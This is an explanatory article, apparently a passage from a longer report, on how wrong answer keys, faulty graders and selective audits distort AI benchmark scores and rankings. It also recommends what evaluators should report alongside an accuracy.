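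After correction, every model did better on the revised questions than on the test as a whole. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this pattern, because models can fail a question that is faulty but not hard. Another possible reason is that models helped check the questions and suggest repairs, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give.

The original errors in HLE also made the models look badly calibrated. On the revised questions, correcting the errors reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63 to 28. Before the correction, the model was penalised for confidence in answers that were often right.

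### Faulty keys and faulty graders in physics

A correct answer can also lose points when the key is right, if the grader fails to recognise it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, separated the two problems by having physicists review questions in their own fields. On four of six benchmarks, they reviewed every question that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on all its attempts:

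| Benchmark | Failed questions | Fault in the question or key | Fault in the grader | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Nearly all the faults in HLE-Physics, the physics part of HLE, were in the questions and answer keys, including ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and wrong answers. In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders, most of the faults were in the grading. In one PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls, the model's answer for the tension, P/(3√6), was equal to the key's √6P/18, but the grader awarded no points.

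A faulty grader lowers scores most for models that write their answers differently from the answer key. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, which moved it from last to first of three models. But it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.3 points on 87 questions, so the two were practically level.

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41.0% to 64.9%.

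### The trouble with checking only the failures

Those scores before and after the audit come from different sets of questions, because Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics and kept the other 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47.3% on all 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those were to removed questions, the same answers would give a score of 82% on the remaining 116. Removing questions could therefore account for the entire rise without any change in answers or grades.

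If the experts are right about the 86 questions, the model's failures on them are no evidence against it, and the higher score, 78.7%, is a better estimate of its accuracy on sound questions. But the procedure has the same weakness as Nahum and colleagues' check of contradicted labels. Reviewers' mistakes can only raise the audited model's score, and faulty questions stay in the test if the model happened to match the wrong answer key.

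Those remaining faulty questions favour the audited model over its rivals. Suppose two equally good models each answer 720 of 900 sound questions correctly and independently match 20 of 100 wrong answer keys. Reviewers check the first model's failures and remove the 80 faulty questions among them. The first model now scores 740 out of 920, or 80.4%. The second keeps its 720 correct answers but matches only about four of the 20 remaining wrong keys, so it scores 78.7%.

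Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the question sets differ, but two of their benchmarks avoid most of this problem. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, they checked every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping one question could have raised the score by little more than a point, so, chance differences between runs aside, most of the gain must come from the repairs. A repair can make a question easier by stating an assumption, but the model could hardly have been expected to guess which convention the question's writer intended.

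They also checked the 56 CritPt challenges for which they had suitable experts. The official solutions are not public, so the experts derived their own. The published score was 32.3% on 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 before any problem statements were repaired, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after repairs. Most of the difference from the published score therefore comes from the choice of challenges, the reference answers and the grading, whose effects can't be separated using the published data.

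A researcher can leave the questions unchanged and rescore answers that models have already given. Xiao and Cai did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) for LegalBench SARA, where models calculate taxes. The original scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with the same 96 questions, answer keys and responses. In another tax benchmark, the program that generated the answer key had left out a rule that a certain line cannot fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers and narrowed the gap between two models.

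Reviewing the answers of every model can take too much work. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, used a compromise. Its developers first reviewed the wrong answers of only a few models, then realised that this was unfair to the others. There were 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check, so they reviewed every remaining answer that had occurred at least six times. They added the valid ones to the key and rescored all the models.

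### Benchmarks for agents

An agent benchmark sets a task, such as fixing a bug, in a working computer environment, and a test program checks the result. This setup has more places for errors than a question with an answer key. The instructions may leave out a requirement that the tests enforce or call for a program that the environment lacks, or the tests may reject a valid solution.

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks of many kinds, working only from the task materials. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks:

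| Type of benchmark | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

People checked 56 of the major faults the auditor reported and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partial matches count. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, roughly a fifth of the tasks would have a confirmed major fault. The auditor also missed faults. It found only 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, addressed in their own repairs, even though it had access to records of agents' attempts.

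Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also changed the ranking of some models. These figures also compare different sets of tasks. An auditor that reads records of failed attempts may also search harder for faults in tasks that agents failed. Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that agents' failures did not explain the additional findings.

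Faulty tests can also make scores too high. In one office task that Xiao and Cai examined, an agent must tell managers what some equipment costs and whether the budget will cover it. Replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget got full marks. Another test allowed gaps of up to 24 hours in a schedule when the instructions allowed only one hour. An audit of only the failed tasks can't find errors like these.

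### When a ranking survives

A wrong answer key for one question can shift the gap between two models by at most two answers, which happens when one model matches the wrong key and the other answers correctly. So if the models answered the same questions, wrong keys alone can't produce a measured lead larger than twice the share of wrong keys. With 3% wrong keys, the lead has to exceed six percentage points to rule this out. Leads among the best models are usually smaller, so this bound seldom shows which model is best.

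Models often keep the same ranking even when some answer keys are wrong, because the errors tend to lower all the models' scores by about the same amount. This is most likely with open-ended questions, where few models will give the same wrong answer as the key. HLE contained far too many errors for the guarantee to apply, yet its ranking held.

Rankings are less reliable if one model trained on labels with the same errors as the test set, if one of the competing models or a close relative was used to screen the examples, or if a grader marks down one model's answers for their style. They are also unstable when every model scores close to chance. Even when the overall ranking barely changes, individual models can move. In Guo's study, correcting ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built with a failure screen, left the order of 103 models largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.93), but models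 in the top ten moved by up to two places.

The size of a correction also depends on whether the original labels still count. When Guo added the correct labels to ImageNet-Hard but still accepted the original ones, the best model gained 8.0 points. When Guo accepted only the correct labels and left out pictures that had none, the same model gained 1.0 point, which may be due to chance. The model had earned many of its original points by matching wrong labels. A corrected score is therefore likely to be too high if the original labels are still accepted.

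### What to report with an accuracy

Readers of a benchmark result need an estimate of the benchmark's noise rate, based on a random sample that includes items the models got right. If experts find 12 wrong answer keys in a random sample of 200 items, the noise rate is probably between 3% and 10%. Though wide, that range is enough to show that a two-point lead at the top could easily be due to wrong keys. Methods that flag unusual patterns of responses, such as the one in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, can find more errors for the same effort, but the share of errors among flagged items is not the benchmark's noise rate.

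Evaluators who correct a test set should report the original and corrected scores on the same items, and the number of items before and after any removals. They should count wrong answer keys, disputed questions, grading errors and model mistakes separately, because each needs a different fix. If the test's builders kept only items that certain models got wrong, they should name those models and say whether people checked the remaining items.

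Publishing the list of removed questions lets others check the decisions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, publishes its list. Its developers had removed 6,113 questions that depended on missing figures and reported the problem as solved, but a second review removed another 2,180, most of them for the same reason. The developers had checked whether their filter removed good questions, but not how many bad ones it missed.

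Benchmarks also need a stated rule for scoring unfinished attempts. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, two models ran out of time on some of the hardest items, and leaving those attempts out inflated their scores. After the researchers reran some of the missing attempts, one model's score fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and the other's from 55.0% to 50.6%. Changing which reference answer the grader used moved the stronger models' scores by up to 2.8 points.

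The code used for an audit can also have faults. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that one of their grading programs could read only 44% of a model's answers on a test of truthfulness and had counted the other 56% as wrong. The resulting accuracy did not show the problem, so a report should also state how many answers the grading program could not read.
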